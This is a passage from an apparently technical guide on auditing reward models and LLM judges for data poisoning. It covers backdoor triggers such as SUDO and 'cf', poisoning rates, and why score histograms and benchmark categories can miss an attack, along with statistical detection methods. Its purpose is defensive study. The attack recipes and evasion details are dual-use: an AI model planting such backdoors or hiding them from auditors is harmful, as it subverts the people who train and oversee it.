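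The difference in accuracy between two reward models equals the gap between their cumulative margin distributions at zero. On ordinary prompts, the gap between the clean 7B model and the one with 10% poisoning is 0.010, below the KS threshold of 0.041 for 2,200 pairs, and the poisoned model is the more accurate of the two. The distributions could differ more at other margins, but the accuracy figures show no sign of the attack.

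With SUDO in the prompts, the gap at zero is at least 0.46, and the same formula gives a required sample of about 18 pairs. At 0.5% poisoning, the required sample is about 39 pairs. The shift is therefore large when the trigger is present, and the auditor's difficulty is not knowing the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr also plotted each test pair's margin on the ordinary prompt (horizontal axis) against its margin with SUDO added (vertical axis). For a clean model the points slope upwards, because adding SUDO makes hardly any difference. As the poisoning rate increases, the slope turns downwards, and the pairs that the model ranks correctly with the most confidence on the ordinary prompt become the ones it gets most confidently wrong with SUDO. A reversed preference produces this pattern, whereas random damage to the model would more likely flatten the slope.

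An auditor needs a candidate trigger to draw this plot, but not a reference model, because the plot compares a model with itself. In the least demanding version of the test, described in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the auditor inserts the candidate just before the marker that opens the assistant's turn, scores both responses again, and checks whether their order reverses. Guessing the trigger is the hard part, since the attack worked about equally well with all six of the other strings Rando and Tramèr tried, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and the made-up word "chuela2502".

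Later attacks depend less on an exact string. *GREAT* (2025) builds triggers around emotion and studies whether they still work in wordings that the poisoned data didn't contain. Such triggers make a list of suspicious strings even less useful, but they may be slightly easier to detect in the histogram. Angry or frightened prompts occur in ordinary conversations, so ε is probably above zero for these triggers, whereas it is zero for "chuela2502".

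Reversing the reward model's preferences took much less poisoned data than changing the policy's behavior. To measure the policy, Rando and Tramèr generated responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, SUDO, then had a clean reward model rate them with the trigger removed. The policy became harmful in response to SUDO on all kinds of prompts only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the rate that had pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50%. A rate of 3% was enough when they trained the policy for twice as long or limited the attack to prompts about murder. They also reused the poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning, so the trigger appeared during the policy's training. Using fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would make this attack harder.

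### Shifted grades in a poisoned judge

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoor attacks "dramatically shift the score distribution" of a judge, a language model that grades responses. Whether a histogram of scores would expose a poisoned judge depends on which responses the judge graded.

In their main experiment, researchers trained a judge to grade responses from 1 to 5. They inserted the rare word "cf" into 10% of the training examples, all graded below 5, and changed those grades to 5. They also trained a second language model to begin every answer with "cf" and had it answer 80 benchmark questions. The average grade rose from 1.51 with both models clean to 4.90 with both poisoned, and the share of top grades rose from zero to 94%.

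Tong and colleagues say they computed the average grades on outputs containing the trigger, so every response in the poisoned histogram contained "cf" and ε was 1. For outputs without the trigger, they report only the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 42.5% to 45.0%. If 0.5% of an audit set contained "cf" and the rest kept its clean grades, the average would rise by 0.017, from 1.51 to about 1.53.

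Some of the other poisoned judges did change on clean text. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, agreement fell from 42.5% to 25.0%. Tong and colleagues suggest that this kind of trigger interferes with what the judge learns about sentence structure in general. A subtler trigger may therefore change ordinary scores more than a rare word does. With 80 questions, though, this fall is only a little over two standard errors.

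Poisoning can also shift the scores very little if the clean judge already gives most responses the grade the attacker wants. When Tong and colleagues reversed the attack so that "cf" earned a competitor the lowest grade, the average fell only from 1.44 to 1.04, because the clean judge had already given a 1 to 69% of the responses. An auditor would see little change in the histogram even with the trigger in every response.

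Poisoned items also don't necessarily have extreme scores. In experiments on models that generate images, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two ways of detecting poisoned preference pairs, by an unusually low reward for the preferred image or by an unusually small margin. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the better method caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones. The experiments tested training data rather than a finished reward model, but they suggest that F_1 can overlap F_0 heavily.

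### Innocent causes of a shift

A reward model's score distribution can shift simply because the text is different. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took an unpoisoned reward model that judged summaries and translated its English test data into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts, and to 65.7% when they translated only the responses. A formula that uses only the two scores in each pair ranked pairs with translated responses as more unusual than English pairs about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

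Even a random split can produce a shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a measurable difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Two random samples would differ this much less than one time in a billion, yet the difference did not harm the classifier. During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses continuously drift away from the text the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking score distributions at that stage, but a shift there is expected and is only weak evidence of poisoning.

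Giving both models identical text, with the correct template for each, rules out different text or a wrong template as the cause of a shift. If the auditor has to compare different text, such as this month's prompts with last month's, Rabanser and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a shift matters. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, label the examples it most confidently assigns to the new set, and check the audited model's accuracy on those examples.

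Even when both models score the same text, their score distributions can differ because the models differ. Small errors in putting the scores on one scale also matter. For normally distributed scores, a mismatch of 0.0125 standard deviations in the mean, or of 2% in the standard deviation, opens a gap of 0.005 between the cumulative curves, which is as large as the biggest gap that poisoning 0.5% of the responses can produce. Two clean reward models trained with different seeds probably differ by more than this in the shape of their score distributions alone.

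More data does not solve the problem. With 148,000 responses per model, the KS test is sensitive enough to detect the poisoning, but it is equally sensitive to the scaling error. In the Trendyol experiment, for example, KS tests flagged every stretch of the table, including all those that Pullu and colleagues had not changed, because some columns held identification numbers that differed between the reference rows and the rest. An auditor who wants to detect rare content is better off comparing the two models' scores response by response, which keeps information that a histogram discards.

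## Searching for unusually high rewards on narrow content

Even without a second model for comparison, an auditor can start by looking for features that the highest-scoring responses share. A feature is any property that some responses have and others lack, such as a word, a brand name, a topic or a writing style. If poisoning has raised the reward for a feature, responses with it score higher than similar responses without it. The auditor doesn't know which feature the attacker chose, so the search has to cover thousands, and testing that many produces false alarms.

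### Why rare effects show in the tail first

Suppose again that the clean scores of 16,000 responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 80 of the responses contain target content. This time the bonus is 3. The average score rises by only 0.015, less than two standard errors. The table shows how many scores are above various thresholds. Its last column shows the excess divided by the standard deviation of the clean count.

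| Threshold | Clean scores above it | Poisoned scores above it | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,040 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2,539 | 2,604 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 364 | 429 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 61 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13 | 17.8 |

An extra 40 scores above zero are hard to detect because the total there is about 8,000 and varies by about 63 by chance. Only 13 of the affected scores are above 4, but they stand out because a clean model would produce even one score that high in only about half of samples this size.

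The best threshold depends on the size of the bonus. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) showed that for small bonuses it is twice the bonus, which is higher than most of the affected scores. For larger bonuses, it is near √(2 ln n), a level that the highest of n clean scores rarely exceeds by much. With 16,000 scores, that level is 4.4, and the rule changes when the bonus is half that, 2.2. An auditor doesn't know the bonus, so a useful statistic has to try many thresholds.

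### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin took the name of their statistic, and its starting point, from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in his class notes in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly finds 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole body of tests at once:

HC(α) = √N · (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

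With N = 250 tests and α = 0.05, the psychologist's result is −0.43. Tukey suggested that 2 or more would mean something. Donoho and Jin's version computes the same quantity at every level up to some limit α₀, often one half, and keeps the largest value. In terms of the sorted p-values, with p(i) the i-th smallest:

HC* = max over i ≤ α₀N of √N · (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i)))

The table's last column shows the results of this calculation at five fixed thresholds. Applying it directly to reward scores requires knowing the exact shape of the tail of the clean score distribution, and few reward models have bell-shaped scores. The calculation works better on p-values, one per feature, each from a test of whether responses with that feature score unusually high.

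Suppose an auditor tests 50,000 features. By chance, about five should have p-values below 0.0001. If 25 do, the statistic is at least (25 − 5)/√5, or 8.9, even if none of the 25 is convincing alone. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations of data with no real effects. With this many tests, a variant of the statistic exceeded about 3.3 in 5% of simulations and about 4.0 in 1%. The variant skips p-values below 1/N, where N is the number of tests, because a single tiny p-value can dominate the original formula. The original's 1% threshold is about 10.

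The simpler alternative to higher criticism is to look only at the smallest p-value. In the 2004 theory, higher criticism is better when the number of affected features is between the fourth root and the square root of N, or about 15 to 224 for 50,000 features, and the two methods do equally well when fewer features are affected. If 58 are affected, their average z-score (the number of standard errors above zero) has to exceed about 1.6 for higher criticism to work and about 1.8 for the smallest p-value to work, which is a modest difference. Those figures come from a theory of very large samples, so both methods need a higher average in practice.

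A planted preference could easily affect dozens of features, since responses that praise an airline also contain "flight", "cabin" and "booking". Features that occur together are correlated, but the simulated thresholds are calculated for uncorrelated features. The auditor can instead shuffle the scores among the responses to each prompt, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times to see what values arise by chance. The two methods can give very different results. On gene data from leukaemia patients, Donoho and Jin got a p-value of about 0.00005 by simulating from a bell curve and about 0.01 by shuffling.

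A high value indicates that some features have real effects, but not which ones. The natural features to read about first are those with p-values no larger than the one at which the maximum occurs.

### From the top responses to a list of features

Given 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each, an auditor can start by centring the scores within each prompt and reading the 100 responses with the highest centred scores. A person may notice an odd recommendation or a recurring phrase that isn't on any prepared list, but is less likely to notice that a common word occurs slightly too often.

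The auditor then groups all the responses by feature. Software can count words and short phrases and pick out names of people, companies and products. To group responses by topic or style, the auditor needs a language model to label each one, or a clustering method that puts similar responses together.

*Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) describes a test that can be applied to words. It compares two tables of counts using an exact binomial test for each entry, then combines the p-values with higher criticism. An auditor could put the words of each prompt's top-scoring response in one table and those of a randomly chosen lower-scoring response in the other, counting each word once per response. A word that occurs in 12 top responses and two lower-scoring ones has a one-sided p-value of 0.0065. A word that occurs in 20 top responses and no lower-scoring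 ones has a p-value just under one in a million. These figures assume that both tables contain about the same amount of text. If the reward model favours long answers, almost every word will occur in more of the top responses, and the test has to allow for that.

A language model can also propose features to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) showed a language model several responses to a prompt with their scores and asked which attributes were more common in the high-scoring ones. They didn't mention that they were looking for biases, so that it wouldn't just list well-known ones. Their program tested the proposed attributes, kept the best and asked for variations on them. One run tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. It began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", an idea that came from a single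 response with a typo. The reward model scored such errors lower, but after three rounds the program reached triple spaces between words, which the reward model rewarded and few auditors would have thought to test.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A feature's raw average score is a poor guide, because it mixes the effect of the feature with the arbitrary level of each prompt. The auditor should compare responses to the same prompt:

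uplift(f) = average over prompts of (mean score with f − mean score without f)

If two of a prompt's 16 responses mention a company and have an average reward of 1.4, and the other 14 average 0.2, that prompt contributes a difference of 1.2. Prompts where all or none of the responses have the feature contribute nothing.

Testing 50,000 features at the usual 5% level would flag about 2,500 clean ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a one-sided threshold of 10⁻⁶ and requires a z-score of about 4.75. (Less strict methods exist, such as false discovery control.) If the uplift is u standard deviations of the centred scores and n responses contain the feature, the z-score is about u√n, so

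n = (4.75/u)²

Detecting an uplift of one standard deviation therefore requires about 23 responses that contain the feature. With 23, random variation would put the result below the threshold about half the time, so the table also gives the number needed for a 90% chance of detection.

| Uplift in standard deviations | Responses for an even chance | Responses for a 90% chance | The latter as a share of 16,000 |
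|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 23 | 37 | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 146 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 565 | 911 | 5.7% |

These numbers are slightly too low because they ignore the error in the average of the responses without the feature. Including it raises 23 to about 25 when each prompt has 15 such responses. The standard deviation also has to come from the whole audit set, because six or 23 responses are too few to estimate it reliably. A threshold of one in a million depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve, and averages of a few skewed scores follow that curve only roughly. Shuffling the scores again for only the flagged features is a sensible check.

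Adding features to the list requires only a few more responses per test. If the auditor tests each of the 50,000 features separately within 30 kinds of prompt, there are 1.5 million tests, the required z-score rises to 5.4, and the number of responses needed for each test rises from 23 to 30. The main difficulty is finding 30 responses that have the feature and answer the right kind of prompt.

The auditor can also test in two passes. A lenient first pass picks the 100 most promising features, and a second pass tests those on fresh responses. The correction then covers only 100 tests, so the required z-score falls to about 3.3, and 11 new responses give an even chance of detecting an uplift of one standard deviation.

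### Confirming an uplift by rewriting

Responses that contain a feature may also be better than those that don't. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) designed an experiment around this problem in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a policy to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't, whenever the prompt contained the phrase "can you". When GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt by quality, the answers with "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for the others. A reward model trained on those rankings learned to favour the word as well as the quality, though nobody had falsified a label.

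Any competent reward model would show positive within-prompt uplift on this policy's answers. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this by having outside reward models with no preference for the word "AI" pick the best of several answers. The share of picks that mentioned "AI" still rose as the number of answers increased.

To separate the two explanations, they had a language model write a pair of answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, identical except that one mentioned "AI". Their own reward model scored the answer mentioning "AI" higher in 76.9% of the pairs, and those answers averaged 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others. At that rate, about 80 pairs would give a 50% chance of passing the 10⁻⁶ threshold, and about ten would be enough if "AI" were the only word being tested.

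Rewriting can mislead an auditor, because a language model asked to insert a brand name may also tidy the prose. In *Best-of-Venom*, for example, clean reward models scored versions rewritten to mention one of the six names higher than the good originals 65% of the time on Reddit data and 22% of the time on HH-RLHF. An auditor who saw only the Reddit result could easily have mistaken it for poisoning.

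*RATE* (2024) corrects for the rewriter's side effects by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the feature and the second removes it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, cancels much of the rewriter's influence because it produced both versions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead used three rewriting models from different companies, reasoning that their side effects would differ.

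They also checked whether a strong language model, acting as a judge, disliked each feature. A feature counted as a bias only if the reward model preferred it and the judge didn't. Of the 17 candidates that survived the earlier rounds, ten passed both tests on new prompts. A judge is also useful in an audit, because it can help separate biases from features that a reward model should score higher, such as a correct citation.

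Plausible explanations often fail this kind of test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. They then added the feature named in the explanation to the losing response and removed it from the winning one. Both changes moved the score in the predicted direction for only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. A language model's account of what the top responses have in common is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing.

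### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI used within-prompt comparison to find the accidental goblin bonus mentioned earlier. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

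Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of ChatGPT's other responses. Because goblin mentions seemed to have increased from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying them.

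OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then helped compare how each reward signal scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it scored outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage measures how often the uplift was positive, not how large it was. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, which affects how strong the evidence is. The smallest number consistent with the percentage is 21, with 16 positive, and chance alone would produce at least that many a little over 1% of the time. A result of 160 out of 210 would practically rule out chance. The concentration in one personality makes the explanation more convincing than the percentage alone would.

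OpenAI already suspected the two words when it made this comparison, and the models had already learned the habit. Testing one suspected word at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.64, so about three responses are enough to detect an uplift of one standard deviation. Detecting the same uplift in a search through 50,000 features takes 23 responses. An audit before training would also have needed enough responses that mentioned goblins, when few of the policy's responses did. If the audit had used the same mix of prompts as ordinary ChatGPT traffic, only 400 of 16,000 responses would have used the Nerdy instructions. An auditor should therefore sample heavily from the exact setting in which the reward will apply.

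The habit also covered more than two words. When OpenAI searched the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons mentioned in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A feature such as "mentions a creature for no reason" would count all these words together when they are used this way, which helps when each word is too rare to test separately.

### Names with a tone, and triggers without fixed words

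*Best-of-Venom* shows why a name alone can be a poor feature to search for. Its poisoned pairs rewarded one tone and penalised the opposite one. On HH-RLHF, the models poisoned to favour praise scored the praising version of a reply above the good original 95.2% of the time, and the critical version below the original 82.0% of the time.

If the margins in these comparisons follow a bell curve, praise raises the reward by about 1.7 standard deviations and criticism lowers it by about 0.9. Nine rewritten pairs with praise would then have an even chance of passing the 10⁻⁶ threshold. If an auditor groups all mentions of the name together, half of them praise and half criticism, the average effect falls to about 0.4 and the same chance requires around 160 pairs. The auditor therefore needs at least two features for each name, one for favourable mentions and one for unfavourable ones. The reward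 models in this 2024 experiment had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the same reasoning applies to any attack that aims for a particular tone.

No fixed list of brands can cover every possible name, so it is safer to use software that recognises names in general, along with a few broad features such as "recommends a specific product". But a bonus for one soft drink is diluted in a broad feature and may not show until the auditor looks at the cases within it one by one.

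Single words are nearly useless as features for detecting the attack in *GREAT*, which is triggered by a violent request from an angry user. The attackers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry sentences that varied in topic, dialect, profanity and sarcasm, then chose a varied set of typical ones to attach to violent prompts. Each sentence occurs only two to four times in the poisoned data, so even an auditor with all of that data would have too few examples of any one sentence to test.

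The poisoned policies also responded to angry sentences that weren't in their training data. Most of the experiments used DPO, which trains no reward model. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests with new angry sentences, and to 28.1% of normal inputs. In a smaller test that did train a reward model, the figures for a 3-billion-parameter model were 75.4% and 22.3%. The experiments measured the policies' answers, so the size of the bonus in the reward model's scores is unknown.

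The search therefore has to include features for themes and emotions, which a language model can label regardless of wording. Some features also have to combine a property of the prompt with a property of the response, because the reward model gives the bonus to harmful answers only when the prompt is both angry and violent. Harmful answers may still score below refusals on average across all violent prompts, so the auditor would need to calculate the uplift of "complies with the request" separately for angry and calm versions of the same request. A language model can write the angry versions.

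However, the auditor first has to think of checking for anger. In the *GREAT* experiments, GPT-5.2 detected more poisoned inputs and raised fewer false alarms when it was given more information about the trigger. It did worst when given only general information about backdoors, which is what an auditor normally has.

### Scoring every word, and how much clean models differ

When answers are very short, an auditor can score every possible answer instead of guessing which ones to test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. At the speed given earlier, scoring all of them takes at most 40 minutes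 for a Llama 3 model and 80 minutes for a Gemma model.

As far as anyone knows, nobody had deliberately poisoned these models, yet their highest-scoring words differed sharply. Two of the models came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" highest and also gave high scores to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. All ten score distributions had a longer tail on the high side, so a handful of unusually high scores is normal in a clean model.

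Christian and colleagues also used the models to rank about 7,500 people, things and ideas taken from Wikipedia. Rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 means complete agreement. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. An auditor who found "Sports bra" at the top of a suspect model's list would reasonably wonder whether someone had poisoned the training data.

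One way to narrow down such oddities is to score the same word as both the best and the worst thing ever. A planted bonus that ignores the prompt should raise a brand name's score on both, whereas most words score well on at most one. The test isn't conclusive, since "sonder" and evasive answers like "depends" also scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, so a famous brand should be compared with other famous brands.

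Scoring single tokens covers less than it seems to, because many names take several tokens, and a bonus that a reward model learned from full paragraphs of praise might not apply to a bare name. Christian and colleagues looked for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score, but the results were often ungrammatical and full of emojis, and a policy would rarely write them.

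Preferences that nobody planted also turn up in ordinary text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and found biases towards length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not in general. It also rewarded made-up details about events that never happened. A thorough search will flag preferences like these in a clean model, so even a statistically significant uplift is weak evidence that someone planted the preference.

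Some of the differences come from the language model that developers build the reward model on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

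The base models' word probabilities already showed the same bias, so an auditor can check whether the base model also favours a flagged word as an answer. If it does, inheritance is a likely explanation. The simplest way to compare two language models is to subtract one model's log probability for each word from the other's, but the largest differences then belong to junk that neither model would write. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted measure recovered those words better than any alternative they tried.

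## Breaking results down by category

Breaking results down by category requires prompts with known good and bad responses, unlike searching for over-rewarded features. The auditor groups the prompts by task and measures how often the reward model prefers the good response in each group. If poisoning affects only one kind of prompt, accuracy should fall in that group even when the overall average hardly changes.

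### Categories in published benchmarks

Most benchmarks for reward models sort their prompts into categories. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) divides the original RewardBench into four main categories containing 23 subsets. Each prompt has two responses, and the reward model gets a point for scoring the better one higher, so random guessing scores about 50%.

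*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also pairs a good response with a bad one, but includes each in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the good response with every version of the bad one gives nine results per prompt. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have three bad responses, and the good one must score highest of the four, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

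| Benchmark | Categories, with number of prompts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 358, Chat Hard 456, Safety 740, Reasoning 1,431 | 50% |
| RM-Bench | Chat 129, Safety 441, Math 529, Code 228 | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality 475, Focus 495, Math 183, Precise Instruction Following 160, Safety 450, Ties 102 | 25%, except in Ties |

In RewardBench 2, the Precise Instruction Following category tests whether a response obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". In Focus, the bad responses miss the point of the prompt, often by answering a slightly different question. In Safety, the good response declines a harmful request and the three bad ones comply.

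The Ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones, then combine the two measures. Neither measure has a chance level of one in four.

### The results of a poisoned reward model

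*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes RewardBench 2 results for the 7-billion-parameter model in which Rando and Tramèr planted the SUDO trigger, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. It compares this model with Beaver-7B, which had safety training, and two strong open Skywork models. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Category | Poisoned 7B | Beaver-7B | Skywork Qwen3-4B | Skywork Llama-3.1-8B |
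|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71.8 | 35.1 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Focus | 42.8 | 24.6 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Factuality | 33.5 | 24.6 | 76.6 | 80.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 31.2 | 24.4 | 45.0 | 61.2 |
| Math | 19.1 | 36.1 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Ties | 0.0 | 15.7 | 84.3 | 86.3 |

Rando and Tramèr planted the trigger in harmlessness data, yet Safety is the poisoned model's best category by 29 points. An auditor who checked the weakest categories first would start with Ties and Math and reach Safety last.

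The weak categories probably have nothing to do with the attack. Most likely, this model never learned these tasks. It got 35 of 183 Math prompts right and 50 of 160 in Precise Instruction Following, both within two standard errors of guessing. The zero in Ties is less bad than it looks, because the scoring appears to be strict. All the Ties figures in the table correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 102, which suggests that prompts were marked correct only if every right answer beat every wrong one. That would seldom happen if a model ordered the answers at random.

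A high Safety result is also weak evidence that a model is clean, because Safety is an easy category. All 20 leading models in *RM-Bench* scored highest on it. Refusals look very different from harmful answers, so a reward model can tell them apart without subtle judgment. Safety accuracy can stay high even when a model gets much worse in other categories. In one experiment in *Preference Instability*, the researchers replaced the activity in one internal layer of Qwen3-4B with an approximate reconstruction and suppressed 200 features in it. In one version, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 59.4% in Focus and from 73.2% to 37.2% in Math, while Safety rose from 92.0% to 93.1%.

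None of these results involve the trigger. On ordinary pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the poisoned model had the highest accuracy of the four, 73.9%. Adding SUDO to the prompt reversed its preference in 92.5% of the pairs it had ranked correctly. The poison can also affect categories other than the one in which the attacker planted it. On pairs built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SUDO reversed 96.9% of the correct rankings.

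Without the trigger, the TruthfulQA results would lead an auditor to suspect the wrong models. The poisoned model got 63.6% of the pairs right, compared with 28.4% for each of the two Skywork models and 14.4% for Beaver-7B. Those three scored far below the 50% chance level, though none is known to be poisoned. The labels may partly explain the low scores, because the researchers marked an answer as bad when a program found its wording too different from the reference answers.

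### Why the comparison with Beaver-7B is not controlled

The poisoned model scores twice as high on Safety as a model with safety training. This suggests that a model with a serious backdoor can still score well on Safety, but the comparison doesn't show how poisoning affects the score, because the models also differ in training data and developer.

Beaver-7B's safety training is also less relevant than it sounds. Safe RLHF, the project it comes from, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and *Preference Instability* lists the reward model. A model that gives helpful answers higher scores could easily do badly on a test where complying is always wrong.

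A controlled comparison needs a clean twin, a model trained the same way on the same pairs, but with the original labels. Rando and Tramèr trained one for their own experiments, and its accuracy on ordinary harmlessness pairs was within about a point of the poisoned model's. *Preference Instability* doesn't give RewardBench 2 results for the clean twin, so the effect of the poisoning on each category is unknown.

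### How much clean models vary

Category results also change for reasons other than poisoning, often by more than an attack would change them. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, preference data and training settings. In one case, training a Qwen model for two passes over the same data instead of one changed the category scores but hardly changed the overall average.

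| Category | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 78.4 |
| Focus | 63.2 | 76.0 |
| Ties | 47.5 | 62.4 |

An auditor who compared these two models without knowing about the extra pass might well suspect an attack on safety. The choice of preference data affects scores by a similar amount. With the same base model, switching from one public dataset to another raised the Focus score from 71.3% to 93.7% and lowered the Factuality score from 74.3% to 62.9%.

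The same model can get different results when different teams test it. Malik and colleagues report 66.3% in Precise Instruction Following for the Skywork Llama model, while *Preference Instability* reports 61.2%. For the Qwen3-4B model, the Ties figures are 67.4 and 84.3, probably because the two teams scored that category differently. The auditor should therefore run the suspect model and the trusted model through the same software rather than compare new results with a published leaderboard.

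A result well below chance deserves attention, because a model that has learned nothing scores near chance and a model with reversed preferences scores lower. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on swapped labels, and the worst averaged 6.1% on RewardBench 2. A clean model can also fall below chance. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in *RM-Bench*, 70.1%, but it scored only 28.4% in Math and 30.7% in Code when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the right one, because it had learned to favour that style.

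### How a category hides a small reversal

Poisoning that covers a narrow topic may affect only a few prompts in a category. Suppose a clean model gets 405 of 450 Safety prompts right, or 90%. An attack reverses nine of the correct ones, which leaves 396, or 88%. The 95% interval around the original result is

±1.96 · √(0.9 × 0.1 / 450) = ±0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points, so the two-point drop is within the range that a different sample of prompts could produce. The drop is even smaller in the headline score. RewardBench 2 averages its six categories with equal weight, so two points in Safety become a third of a point overall.

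Both models answer the same prompts, so the auditor can compare their results prompt by prompt. Prompts on which the models agree give no information about a difference between them. Among the rest, the auditor counts the losses, which only the trusted model got right, and the gains, which only the suspect model got right. If neither model is better, each of these prompts is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

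Suppose the suspect model lost nine prompts and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004, so the matched test detects a change that isn't visible from the two percentages alone.

However, two clean models rarely agree on all the other prompts. Suppose that retraining alone would make the suspect model wrong on 21 prompts that the trusted model gets right, and right on 21 that the trusted model gets wrong. If the attack reverses nine more prompts, the first number rises to 30. Accuracy still falls by two points, but the p-value is now 0.26, so the drop is not statistically significant. The attack would have to reverse about 16 prompts, instead of nine, to bring the p-value below 0.05.

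Breaking the category into smaller slices helps if the affected prompts end up together. Suppose all nine affected prompts belong to a slice of 30 about one type of harm, and the clean model gets 27 of the 30 right. Accuracy in that slice then falls from 90% to 60%. Retraining alone would change only about three answers in a slice that size, so the auditor might see ten losses and one gain, for a p-value of about 0.01. The smaller slice excludes most of the unrelated disagreements and keeps the whole effect. However, testing many more slices produces more false alarms, which makes it harder to choose alarm thresholds.

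In easy slices, the average margin can be much more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose margins in a slice of 30 prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack lowers their average from 3 to 2. Expected accuracy falls from 99.9% to 97.7%, or less than one extra mistake, but the average margin falls by more than five standard errors. Safety prompts often have large margins, so an auditor should record both measures.

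### Poisoning that favours longer answers

Poisoning can change a reward model's results in one category while barely affecting another. An early example is RankPoison, the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues that swaps labels to encourage longer answers. It lowered the reward model's accuracy at choosing the safer response only from 69.92% to 68.95%, but raised the share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher from 41.52% to 50.17%.

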